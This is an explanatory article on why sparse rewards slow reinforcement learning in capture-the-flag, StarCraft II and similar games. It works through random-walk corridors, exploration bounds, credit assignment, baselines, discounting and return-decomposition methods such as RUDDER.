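# Sparse rewards in capture-the-flag and real-time strategy games, and why they slow reinforcement learning

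## Games that reward only a few events

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and it is called sparse when it is zero at almost every step, as it is in many competitive games. In capture the flag, two sides try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and players score only when they grab a flag, bring one home or tag an opponent. In StarCraft II, each side builds a base and an army, and the rules give only a win, a draw or a loss at the end.

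Sparse rewards slow learning for two reasons. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, which seldom leads to a flag capture or a won match, so the first reward can take a very long time to arrive. When it arrives, it is a single number after hundreds or thousands of actions, sometimes by several players, with no indication of which actions earned it. To address these problems, researchers have tried extra rewards for progress, recordings of human play, bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, and competition between learning players.

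### One round of capture the flag

Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, studied a small version of capture-the-flag with two simulated robot boats. The field measures 160 by 80 metres, and each boat has a base with a flag in its own half. The attacker must come within ten metres of the defender's flag to grab it, then return to its own base. The defender tags the attacker by coming within ten metres of it inside the defender's half.

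The state describes the game at one moment, here the position and heading of each boat. At each time step, each player picks an action, which in this game is a speed and a heading. A player's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and learning means improving that policy. The boats then move, the game enters a new state, and each player receives its reward for that step. An episode is one round of the game. It begins with both boats at their bases and ends when the attacker brings the flag home, one boat tags the other, a boat leaves the field or time runs out. Grabbing the flag does not end the episode, because the attacker still has to get home.

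What the player tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the attacker earns one point for grabbing the flag after 60 steps and two more for reaching home after 120. Kliem and Dasgupta used γ = 0.99 in training, which makes the return from the start of the round 0.99⁶⁰ × 1 + 0.99¹²⁰ × 2, or about 1.15, although the plain sum is 3. After 100 steps, only the reward for reaching home is still to come, so the return is 2 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.64.

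A player in the middle of a round does not know how it will end, so many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. If three in four rounds that pass through a certain state end in a capture twenty steps later, and the fourth ends after the same delay in a tag that costs the attacker two points, the value of that state is 0.75 × 1.64 − 0.25 × 1.64, or about 0.82. This value holds only for the policies that produced those rounds, and the same state is worth less against a better defender.

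### Several players at once

When a single player learns against an opponent with a fixed rule of play, the opponent is simply part of the surroundings, and the game is a Markov decision process: the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the player's action. Once the opponent learns too, this model no longer fits, because the same action in the same state leads to different results as the opponent changes. The usual model is then the Markov game, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) credits to Littman's work of 1994. It has five parts:

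- a set S of states;
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each player i;
- a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all players together;
- a reward function Rᵢ for each player;
- the discount factor γ.

Game theorists call the same object a stochastic game. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the two names differ only in emphasis, with "stochastic" emphasizing the randomness of the transitions and "Markov" their lack of memory.

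Each player tries to maximise its own expected return,

Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᴺₜ) ],

and every player's policy affects this expectation. A policy is therefore good or bad only relative to the policies around it. What theorists look for in place of a single best policy is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own alone.

Games can be classified by how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines a two-player zero-sum game as one in which the second player receives −R whenever the first receives R, so the two rewards cancel at every step. All other games are general-sum. Team games combine the first two types. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies StarCraft II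 and Dota 2 matches as zero-sum between teams, while members of the same team need to cooperate. Kliem and Dasgupta's boats compete, but their game is not strictly zero-sum, because an attacker tagged before it grabs the flag loses one point while the defender gains two.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are interchangeable, meaning that if the players take their policies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is also an equilibrium. This matters when choosing training opponents, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* connects it with the safety of mixing trained opponents. The property can fail in other games.

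Learning players often train by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned this way to play at close to the level of the best humans. Self-play needs no human opponents or recorded games, and the opposition improves along with the learner. But Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) warned in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that self-play can be unstable, so they trained a population of 30 different capture-the-flag agents on one another instead.

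### How sparse is sparse

Kliem and Dasgupta write the sparse reward of their game as a formula. Leaving out the labels for the two players, it is

R(s) = C · c(s) if s is an event state, and R(s) = 0 otherwise.

The event states are those in which a scored event happens: a tag, a grab, a capture, or a boat going out of bounds. The term c(s) is the number of points for that event, and the constant C scales the points up. Kliem and Dasgupta also include a second, internal term in the reward. They first set it to zero everywhere and later use it for their extra rewards.

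The reward formula does not depend on how the player reached the event. An attacker that sails straight to the flag receives the same points for the grab as one that first wanders for a thousand steps. Their returns differ only because the discount factor reduces the value of later rewards.

Rewards differ in how often they are non-zero. The sparsest is the outcome reward, a single number at the end of the match. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the usual form for board games, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 0 for every position before the end. An event reward comes whenever a named event happens, as in the formula above. A dense reward is non-zero at many or most steps. A walking robot might receive a reward at each step in proportion to the distance it has just moved forward, and a designer could similarly reward a boat for every metre it moves closer to the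 enemy flag.

Some reward functions fall between sparse and dense. Google Research Football, a simulated football game built for research, comes with two reward functions, as Li and colleagues describe. SCORING rewards goals. CHECKPOINT adds smaller rewards as the ball moves towards the opponent's goal, which makes it denser than an ordinary event reward, but many steps still bring no reward.

Reward density also depends on the player's skill. The capture-the-flag matches of Jaderberg and colleagues lasted five minutes, or about 4,500 steps. A pair of trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than a pair of humans, so the agents must have averaged at least one capture every 280 steps or so. A beginner under the same rules may finish a match without capturing any flags, so the reward is sparsest for the players who most need to learn from it.

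### Why designers keep sparse rewards

Designers often avoid rewarding every sensible-looking move, though doing so would be easy, because a sparse reward fixes the goal and leaves the method open. Ding describes specifying a goal without prescribing behavior as the central idea of reinforcement learning.

Rewarding events other than winning can teach a program the wrong goal. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. This reward looks harmless because taking pieces is usually good play, but the program maximises the reward whether or not it leads to a win. A reward of +1 for a win avoids this problem because it rewards exactly what the designer wants.

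Maximising rewards for game events already differs a little from maximising the chance of winning. In Jaderberg and colleagues' version of capture the flag, players score points for various game events, but the team with the most flag captures wins. A player that maximised its points would therefore not necessarily maximise its team's chance of winning. The difference is smaller in the boat game, because the side with more points wins.

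Sparse rewards, however, slow training. Jaderberg and colleagues judged the outcome alone too sparse for reinforcement learning to be effective in their game, so they looked for a more frequent reward that still encouraged winning. Most work on these games involves a similar trade-off, because a denser reward usually speeds up learning but also depends more on the designer's guesses about what good play looks like.

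### What the games have in common

Researchers classify these games differently. Kliem and Dasgupta call capture the flag a real-time strategy game. Li and colleagues classify the best-known version, a mode of Quake III Arena, as a first-person shooter, a game in which the player sees through one character's eyes. Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, belongs to a separate genre, the multiplayer online battle arena.

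The core difficulties of real-time strategy games, according to *Action Guidance* (2020), are simultaneous and durative actions (players act at the same time, and an action may take several steps to complete), a large branching factor (a great many possible moves at each step) and decisions in real time. The boat game has two players acting at once and in real time, but each commands a single boat and there is no base to build, so the label fits it only loosely. The genre matters less here than what the games share. All players act at once, matches are long and scoring events are few. Li and colleagues give figures for the length of a match, with the board game Go as a comparison:

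| Game | Genre | Steps per match | What decides the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Board game | about 150 | The larger area on the board |
| Google Research Football | Sports game | 3,000 | Goals |
| Quake III capture the flag | First-person shooter | 4,500 | Flag captures |
| StarCraft II | Real-time strategy | about 14,400 | Destroying the opponent's base |
| Dota 2 | Multiplayer online battle arena | about 20,000 | Destroying the opponent's base |

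OpenAI Five, the system OpenAI built to play Dota 2, chose an action every fourth frame. A 45-minute match lasts about 81,000 frames, so the system made about 20,000 decisions per match. A reward based only on the outcome would therefore give one informative number per 20,000 decisions, compared with one per 150 moves in Go.

Most of these games also hide part of the state. A Quake player sees only what is in front of its character, and in StarCraft II a "fog of war" covers every area where a side has no units nearby. The policy has to choose actions based on partial observations, often with memory of earlier ones.

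### Two families of learning algorithm

Experiments on these games often use two families of algorithm. One family, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly by making an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the value function predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used of these methods in game research, keeps learning stable by removing any gain from changing an action's probability by a large amount in a single update.

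Value-learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the return expected from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. The player mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The deep Q-network (DQN) holds these estimates in a neural network, because a table of all states would be far too large, and trains the network on random samples from a store of past steps. Kliem and Dasgupta ran both DQN and PPO on the boat game, and PPO settled on a policy sooner and played better.

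## Why the first reward takes so long to find

Both families of algorithm learn by comparing returns, which are all zero until some reward arrives. If Q-learning, the value-learning method on which DQN builds, starts with every estimate at zero, each update leaves the estimate at zero because the reward and the best estimate for the next state are both zero. All actions remain tied, so the player picks among them at random. Always breaking ties in the same order would be riskier, as Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, because the player could go round in a circle forever. Replaying stored steps, as DQN does, does not help at this stage either, because every stored reward is zero.

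Policy-gradient methods stall in a similar way. If every return is zero and the value function predicts zero, no action becomes more likely. In practice, neural networks start with small random estimates instead of exact zeros, so the early updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. *Action Guidance* suggests that these updates can do harm. Some agents settled too early on a narrow set of actions, apparently after too many updates on rounds without reward. The paper proposes skipping those updates.

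Training can also end before an agent finds its first reward. In MicroRTS, the small strategy game used in the same work, some agents never produced a combat unit, although the reward was for producing one.

### Two corridors

How long a random search takes depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. Consider a corridor of n cells, numbered from 0, with the player starting in cell 0 and the flag just past the last cell. To reach the flag, the player needs n more forward steps than backward ones. At each step it chooses at random between a correct action, which moves it one cell forward, and a wrong one.

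In the step-back corridor, a wrong action moves the player back one cell. Cell 0 is a closed end, where both actions lead forward. Let dₖ be the average number of steps the player needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1. In cell 0 this is 1. In any later cell, the player moves forward at once half the time. Otherwise it lands in cell k − 1 and has to return to cell k and try again, so

dₖ = 1 + ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = dₖ₋₁ + 2.

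The successive cells therefore take 1, 3, 5, 7, … steps, and the first n odd numbers add up to n². A corridor of 20 cells takes 400 steps on average. (If a wrong action in cell 0 wasted a turn instead, the total would be n(n + 1), or 420.)

In the tag corridor, a wrong action sends the player all the way back to cell 0, as a tag might, and a wrong action in cell 0 leaves it there. Let Tₖ be the average number of steps from the start to the first arrival in cell k. Having reached cell k, the player takes one more step. Half the time this step succeeds, and half the time the player is back at the start with the whole journey ahead of it:

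Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + 1 + ½Tₖ₊₁, which gives Tₖ₊₁ = 2Tₖ + 2.

Starting from T₀ = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, following Tₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. A 10-cell corridor takes 2,046 steps on average, and a 20-cell corridor takes 2,097,150. Adding one more cell to the 20-cell corridor lengthens the average search by 41 steps if each mistake sends the agent back one cell, and by about 2.1 million if it sends the agent back to the start.

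Koenig solved almost the same corridor under the name "reset state space". Its start cell has only the forward action, which lowers the average for 20 cells to about 1.6 million steps, but the average still doubles with each added cell. Adding more actions slows the search much further. With four actions per cell, only one of them right, the 10-cell tag corridor takes about 1.4 million steps on average instead of 2,046. Real-time strategy games offer far more than four actions.

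A time limit can make even the step-back corridor hard. Suppose each round ends after 20 steps and the flag is 20 cells away. The player must then move forward on every step. The first step always goes forward, but each of the other 19 has only a one-in-two chance of doing so. On average, the player reaches the flag once in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, rounds, which is about 10 million steps of play.

Capture the flag is somewhere between the two corridors, because a boat that steers badly loses only a little ground and can turn back, but a tag ends the round and the next one starts at the base.

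### When random steps lead away from the goal

A search can take exponential time even when the player is never sent back to the start. Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero and a reward only at the goal. Until the learner first reaches the goal, it follows a random walk. If more than half of the actions that change its distance from the goal lead away from it, the search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal.

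Whitehead calculated how long it takes to reach a goal ten steps from the start as the space around them grows. When exactly half of the actions led away from the goal, the time grew in proportion to the greatest possible distance from it. When slightly more than half did, the time soon became impractically long.

In the step-back corridor, even a slight bias toward the wrong action greatly delays the first reward. If the wrong action has a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the average number of steps to reach the reward rises from 400 to about 2,500 for 20 cells, and from 10,000 to about 26 billion for 100 cells.

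Whitehead expected that in many interesting tasks, a random action would be more likely to lead away from the goal than toward it. A robot that assembles an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly do something useless or harmful, because the parts have to go on in roughly the right order. Building a base and an army in a strategy game also has to follow a rough order. The proof covers much more regular tasks, in which actions always have the same result, every action can be undone by another, and all states between the goal and the outer edge offer the same mix of good and bad moves. Whitehead thought that less regular tasks would behave similarly, and that the result would extend to other algorithms that begin with an unbiased search.

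Running many learners at once helps only a little. Whitehead found that when equally inexperienced learners watch one another, the search time falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number. In the tag corridor, a thousand learners could therefore handle a corridor only about ten cells longer than one learner could in the same time.

In Koenig's "quicksand" corridor, a wrong action moves the agent back only one cell, but two of the three actions in each cell are wrong. Random play needs about 4,060 steps to get through ten cells and 4.2 million to get through twenty, which is twice as long as in the tag corridor. Random search does much better when every move has a matching move back, as in a maze or on a grid. In *Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons therefore warn against judging search methods on grids, where even methods that do very badly elsewhere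 perform well.

Policy-gradient methods face the same problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) shows this with a corridor where, again, two actions lead back and one leads forward. Each round lasts just long enough for a perfect run. With 20 cells, a random policy reaches the goal in one round out of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In every other round the reward is zero, so the estimated gradient, which is the direction in which the algorithm should change the policy, is also zero.

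Kakade also points out that this estimate is quite accurate in size. The true gradient is almost zero too, because a policy that almost never succeeds will still almost never succeed after a small change. If the policy steps forward with the same probability p in every cell, it succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the slope of this curve is n · pⁿ⁻¹. For 20 cells, the slope is about 0.00000002 at p = ⅓ and 2.7 at p = 0.9. The gradient therefore gives the algorithm a clear direction for improvement only when p is already high. The argument assumes that the policy starts out random and that the algorithm learns only from rounds played by that policy.

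These are worst cases, and simple random exploration has worked in many domains. Liu and Brunskill (2018) started from that success and derived bounds for Q-learning with random-walk exploration. The bounds depend on the structure of the task, and they show that the random walk is efficient under suitable conditions. The two 20-cell corridors differ in this structure. The reward is equally sparse in both, but random play finds it five thousand times faster in one than in the other.

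### How the form of the reward changes the search

Whitehead's exponential result depends on rewarding the agent only at the goal and starting its estimates at zero. Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing either choice can make the search tractable.

Suppose the player loses one point for every action until it reaches the goal. The first time it tries an action, its estimate for that action drops below zero. Untried actions still have estimates of zero, so the player prefers them. The penalty therefore records where the player has already been, although it gives no information about where the goal is. With this reward, Q-learning reaches the goal in on the order of n³ steps at worst, where n is now the number of states, according to *Exploration with and without a Map*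 (Koenig and Simmons, 1993).

One of their examples is a tag corridor five steps long. Even when every tie goes to the action that leads back to the start, Q-learning with the penalty reaches the goal in 21 steps. A random walk through the same corridor takes 46 steps on average, and the gap widens quickly as the corridor gets longer.

The other change keeps the reward at the goal and starts every estimate at one instead of zero. The estimate for an action that brings no reward then falls from 1 to γ, so the player again prefers actions it has not yet tried. Koenig proves that the worst case is of the same order, n³. Both changes speed up the search, and the best policy is still the shortest path to the goal. Exploration bonuses, which reward a player for reaching unfamiliar situations, rest on a similar idea.

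A cleverer search cannot improve on this order of growth in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons describe a set of states in which any method that isn't given the effects of its actions in advance may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states, because it may have to try every action that leads back before the one that leads forward. Planning with a map of the known states helps in some other cases.

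Kearns and Singh (1998), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, extended polynomial bounds on exploration to Markov decision processes in general, including those with random transitions. The number of actions their algorithms need is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions available and the length of time over which rewards count. A sparse reward therefore does not force an exponential search by itself, but does so when combined with exploration that keeps no record of what the player has tried.

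Competitive games violate several assumptions behind the n³ result. Koenig and Simmons assume that actions have fixed effects, that the player always knows the exact state and can get from any state to any other, that there are no other players, and that the environment does not change. They also assume that a round ends only when the player reaches the goal. In the boat game, a boat can end the round by leaving the field, so a boat penalized for every step could learn to leave quickly unless leaving were penalized more than staying.

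The number of states is another obstacle. Dividing the boats' field into one-metre squares gives 12,800 positions for each boat and about 164 million combinations for two, even without their headings. A polynomial bound is much better than an exponential one in theory, but the cube of 164 million is about 4 × 10²⁴, and a player still cannot visit the states one by one. It has to use a neural network to generalise from the few it has seen.

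### Rare events and certain outcomes

Event rewards and outcome rewards can both leave an untrained player with only zero rewards, for different reasons. The player may never trigger the event that earns an event reward. If random play does not lead it to grab the flag, it can play any number of rounds without receiving the reward for doing so.

An outcome reward arrives at the end of every match, but a player can learn from it only if the results vary. If neither side can capture a flag, every match is a draw and the reward is always zero. The same happens in a strategy game with a time limit if neither side can destroy the other's base. In Go, even random play usually leaves one side with the larger area, so a beginner facing another beginner wins about half its games from the start. Its only difficulty is working out which moves were responsible for the result.

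A long run of defeats teaches the player little more than a long run of draws. Once the value function predicts −1, another −1 favours none of the actions that led to it. With a discount factor below 1, a later defeat counts for slightly less than an early one, so the player may learn to hold out longer, but this doesn't necessarily bring it closer to winning.

Penalties for specific events can even slow the search. In the boat game, a beginner that sails into the defender's half is likely to incur the one-point penalty for an early tag long before it earns the reward for a grab. Staying at home earns zero, which is better than −1, so the attacker may learn to avoid the only part of the field where it could score. Koenig and Simmons's penalty has the opposite effect because it applies to every action and so penalizes waiting as much as exploring.

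Event rewards help most when they divide a long search into shorter ones. A reward halfway along the 20-cell tag corridor would act like the reward for grabbing the flag before carrying it home. Random play reaches this halfway reward after 2,046 steps on average. Once the player has learned to walk there without a mistake, it needs about 12,300 more steps to find the end, because it must repeat the ten-step walk after each failed attempt. Both searches together take about 14,000 steps, plus the time for learning the first half, compared with 2.1 million steps without the halfway reward.

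### Opponents who make events rarer

In the corridors, the only obstacle is the player's own ignorance. An opponent adds another, and unlike a wall it can improve. Suppose a defender guards the 20-cell tag corridor and sends the attacker back to the start with some fixed probability at each step, even when the attacker has chosen the right action. If p is the probability that a step succeeds, the average time to a capture is (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p). For an attacker that picks the right action half the time and one that picks it 95% of the time, this gives:

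| Chance of a tag at each step | Steps per capture, untrained attacker | Steps per capture, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 million | 36 |
| 10% | 15.7 million | 151 |
| 30% | 2.0 billion | 10,400 |

A defender that tags the attacker on one step in ten makes an untrained attacker's search more than seven times as long. The trained attacker's column shows that captures can also become rare again after they have become common. If the defender goes from tagging on 0% of steps to 30% while the attacker doesn't change, captures fall from one every 36 steps to one every 10,400. In terms of Whitehead's analysis, a better defender raises the share of steps that lead away from the goal, and a modest improvement may push that share past one half, where the search time becomes exponential.

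Real defenders do not tag at a constant rate, and attackers learn to go around them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what happens in any particular game. The two sides' rewards also depend on each other. As the defender improves, it collects more tags while the attacker keeps coming, but it stops collecting them if the attacker gives up and stays at home.

Self-play avoids the worst mismatch at the start, because an untrained attacker faces an untrained defender that seldom gets in its way. But two untrained agents may draw every game. Games against a strong opponent would have a winner, but the untrained agent would always lose. An agent learns most readily from opponents it sometimes beats, so its opponents have to get stronger as it does.

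## Why a late reward says little about which action earned it

A player that has begun to win still has to work out which of its actions led to the wins, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) expresses an action's influence as the reward expected some number of steps later if the player takes that action, minus the reward expected if it follows its usual policy. In a long match this difference is tiny for most actions, and the player never observes it directly, because it sees only the result, which depends on all the actions together.

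### One multiplier for the whole match

The policy-gradient method shows the difficulty most plainly. Let τ stand for everything that happens in a match, z(τ) for its result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network. If Pθ(τ) is the probability that the match goes as it did, the expected result is

J(θ) = Σ Pθ(τ) · z(τ), summed over all possible matches.

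Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, the gradient ∇J equals the average of z(τ) · ∇log Pθ(τ) over matches played with the current policy. The probability of a match is a long product of the player's action probabilities and the game's own transition probabilities, which include the moves of a fixed opponent. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. This leaves

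∇J = E[ z(τ) · Σₜ ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Each term in the sum is the change to θ that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and the formula multiplies each term by the same z. The algorithm therefore makes all 4,500 of a player's actions more likely after a won Quake match, including the blunders, and makes them all less likely after a loss. A common refinement counts only the rewards that come after each action, but it changes nothing here because the only reward comes after the last action.

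The estimate is still correct on average, because blunders occur in more losses than wins, but it is noisy. When z is always +1 or −1, the average squared size of the estimate is the sum of the average squared sizes of its terms, so it grows in proportion to the length of the match. The result stays between −1 and +1 however long the match lasts, so each action tends to have less influence on it in a longer match.

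### What a baseline removes

Most algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, usually the value function's estimate for the current state. The multiplier for action aₜ becomes z − V(sₜ), which is positive only if the match went better than expected from that point. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities in a state add up to 1 whatever θ is. The terms ∇log π therefore average to zero in that state, and still do when multiplied by a number that depends only on the state.

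The baseline helps a great deal when a player wins 90% of its matches. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Without a baseline, nine matches in ten reinforce everything the player did. With a baseline of 0.9, the update is multiplied by only 0.1 after a win and by −0.9 after a loss. But when equal players receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average result is already zero, so subtracting the baseline at the start of the match changes nothing.

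Later in the match, the baseline corrects for luck that came before an action, but not for luck that comes after it. A team that is already two flags ahead has a high chance of winning, so a win gives its remaining actions little extra credit. But suppose a flag carrier with a 60% chance of winning turns the wrong way, which cuts the chance to 30%, and its teammates then win the match anyway. The wrong turn gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so the algorithm makes it more likely.

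*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts. One comes from visiting only some of the states, one from trying a single action in each, and one from seeing only a single continuation after that action. A baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action. On a simulated humanoid robot trained with ordinary discounted returns, the variance from the continuation was much larger than the variance from the action that remained after subtracting a good baseline. Learned value functions fell well short of ideal ones, so they left some of the removable variance in place. The tests did not include competitive games, where an opponent's choices would add to the variance from the continuation.

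### How many matches it takes to notice a good action

Suppose that turning right at the first junction wins 50% of matches and turning left wins 51%. To compare them, the player tries each turn in n matches. The standard error of the difference between the two observed win rates is

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / n), or about √(0.5 / n).

For the true difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.5 / 0.01², or about 20,000 matches for each turn. At five minutes a match, the 40,000 matches for both turns would take 139 days of continuous play. Even then, the observed difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

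Now suppose the player receives an event reward for grabbing the flag, and that turning left raises the chance of a grab from 20% to 30%. The same calculation gives 4 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1², or about 150 tries for each turn. Most of the saving comes from the larger effect, since a difference ten times as large takes a hundredth of the data. The effect is larger because the grab comes soon after the turn, before much else can affect it. But the player has learned only that turning left leads to more grabs, which may or may not win more matches.

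A learning algorithm does not need 40,000 separate matches for each of thousands of decisions, because each match provides evidence about every action in it and a neural network pools evidence from similar situations. But small effects on a win-or-lose result still take a great many matches to detect.

### What discounting cuts off

With a discount factor below 1, a reward counts for less the longer it comes after an action. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its value, and one 4,500 steps away counts for about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A player rewarded only for the result of a Quake match would therefore learn practically nothing about its opening moves.

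As a rule of thumb, discounting drops effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps to appear. Raising γ restores them but adds noise. The last column of the table below gives the variance of the return in an endless game where each step gives an independent random reward with variance 1.

| Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Weight of a reward 4,500 steps away | Variance of the return |
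|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 0.41 | 2,500 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9998 multiplies the variance by 50, so the player needs about 50 times as much data to estimate a return with the same precision. If the only reward is the final result, no other rewards add noise, but a higher γ gives thousands of early actions nearly full weight, and they all share the same noisy multiplier. In value learning, if every estimate is off by a small amount ε in the same direction, the errors can also build up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 5,000ε at γ = 0.9998.

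Discounting can also change what the player prefers. At γ = 0.99, two points 70 steps from now are worth slightly less than one point now. Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total as the real goal and use γ to reduce noise. They point out that discounting biases the gradient however accurate the value function is.

### Passing a reward back step by step

Value-learning methods do not have to wait for the end of the match to judge an action. They compare the estimates before and after it:

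δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

With γ close to 1, the flag carrier's wrong turn gets δ ≈ 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which correctly identifies it as a mistake even though the team went on to win. This works only if the value function already estimates both chances of winning accurately. If it still predicts 50% everywhere, δ is practically zero for every action except the last one in the match.

Q-learning passes a final reward back to earlier actions slowly. After the first win, it changes only its estimate for the last action. The next time the player passes through the same states, the estimate for the action before that changes too, and so on. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that if all estimates start at zero and the only reward r comes at the end, the estimate for an action i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i. That update has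 size αⁱ⁺¹ · r, where the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between an estimate and its target that each update closes. With α = 0.1, the first update ten steps before the end is a hundred-billionth of the reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem gives only the size of the first update, and later updates can be much larger. If the player repeats the same path every episode, the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the delay. With α = 0.1, for example, the estimate 100 steps from the end reaches half its correct value after about 1,000 episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set this case aside and consider players whose paths vary at random, as they do in any real match.

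Using the full return avoids the wait but makes the estimates noisy again. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that randomness at one late step adds to the variance of the return from every earlier state that can lead there. The number of these states at first grows exponentially with the delay, then linearly once most of the reachable states are affected.

One-step estimates thus have low variance but a large bias while the value function is wrong, and full returns have no such bias but high variance. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, blends the two:

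Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the full discounted return minus the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value, and the MicroRTS agents in *Action Guidance* also learned from this kind of estimate. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, a change in value 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.002, so for long delays the method relies almost entirely on the value function. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because more data reduces variance, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

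### Moving the reward to where it was earned

RUDDER replaces the delayed reward with rewards at each step. It trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final return from what has happened so far. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of winning jumps from 50% to 80% when a player grabs the flag, the player receives 0.3 at that moment instead of waiting for the result. A correction at the end keeps each episode's total reward the same, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged.

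One test of RUDDER used a 15-by-15 grid in which only the first two of 20 moves mattered. Going up and then right lost 50 points at once and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening in fewer episodes than value learning or several forms of reward shaping. In the tests that varied the delay, its lead grew rapidly as the delay increased.

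The results on 52 Atari games were less one-sided. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in 23, averaged over three training runs. The improvement was clearest in four games the researchers had picked for their long delays, including Bowling, where the score comes only after the ball rolls down the lane. The researchers also warn that the prediction network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. In the Atari tests they trained it on stretches of 500 frames, which would cover only a small part of a match lasting thousands of steps.

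Some later methods do not search for key moments. In its overview of the field, *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the return equally among all steps. A single episode then gives no information about which step mattered, so telling good actions from bad ones requires comparing many episodes.

### Learning from one number per episode

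Theorists have asked how much a learner loses when it receives feedback only once per episode. They usually measure the loss as regret, which is how much less total reward the learner earns than the best policy would. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that sees which states and actions occurred but only the sum of their rewards. Each episode gives one equation. If visiting X and Y brings 3 points in total, X and Z bring 1, and Y and Z bring 2, then X must be worth 1, Y 2 and Z 0. With noisy rewards, the learner finds the best fit to all its equations. The regret of their practical algorithm still grows with the square root of the number of episodes. But for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the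 bound is larger than the best one for step-by-step rewards by a factor of about S^(3/2) · A · √H. They left open how much of this gap a better algorithm could close.

A win or a loss gives less information than a sum of rewards. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can still learn from a single success or failure per episode, again with square-root regret, if the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as a function of some score for the whole episode. The regret bound has an extra factor that becomes large where the curve is flat.

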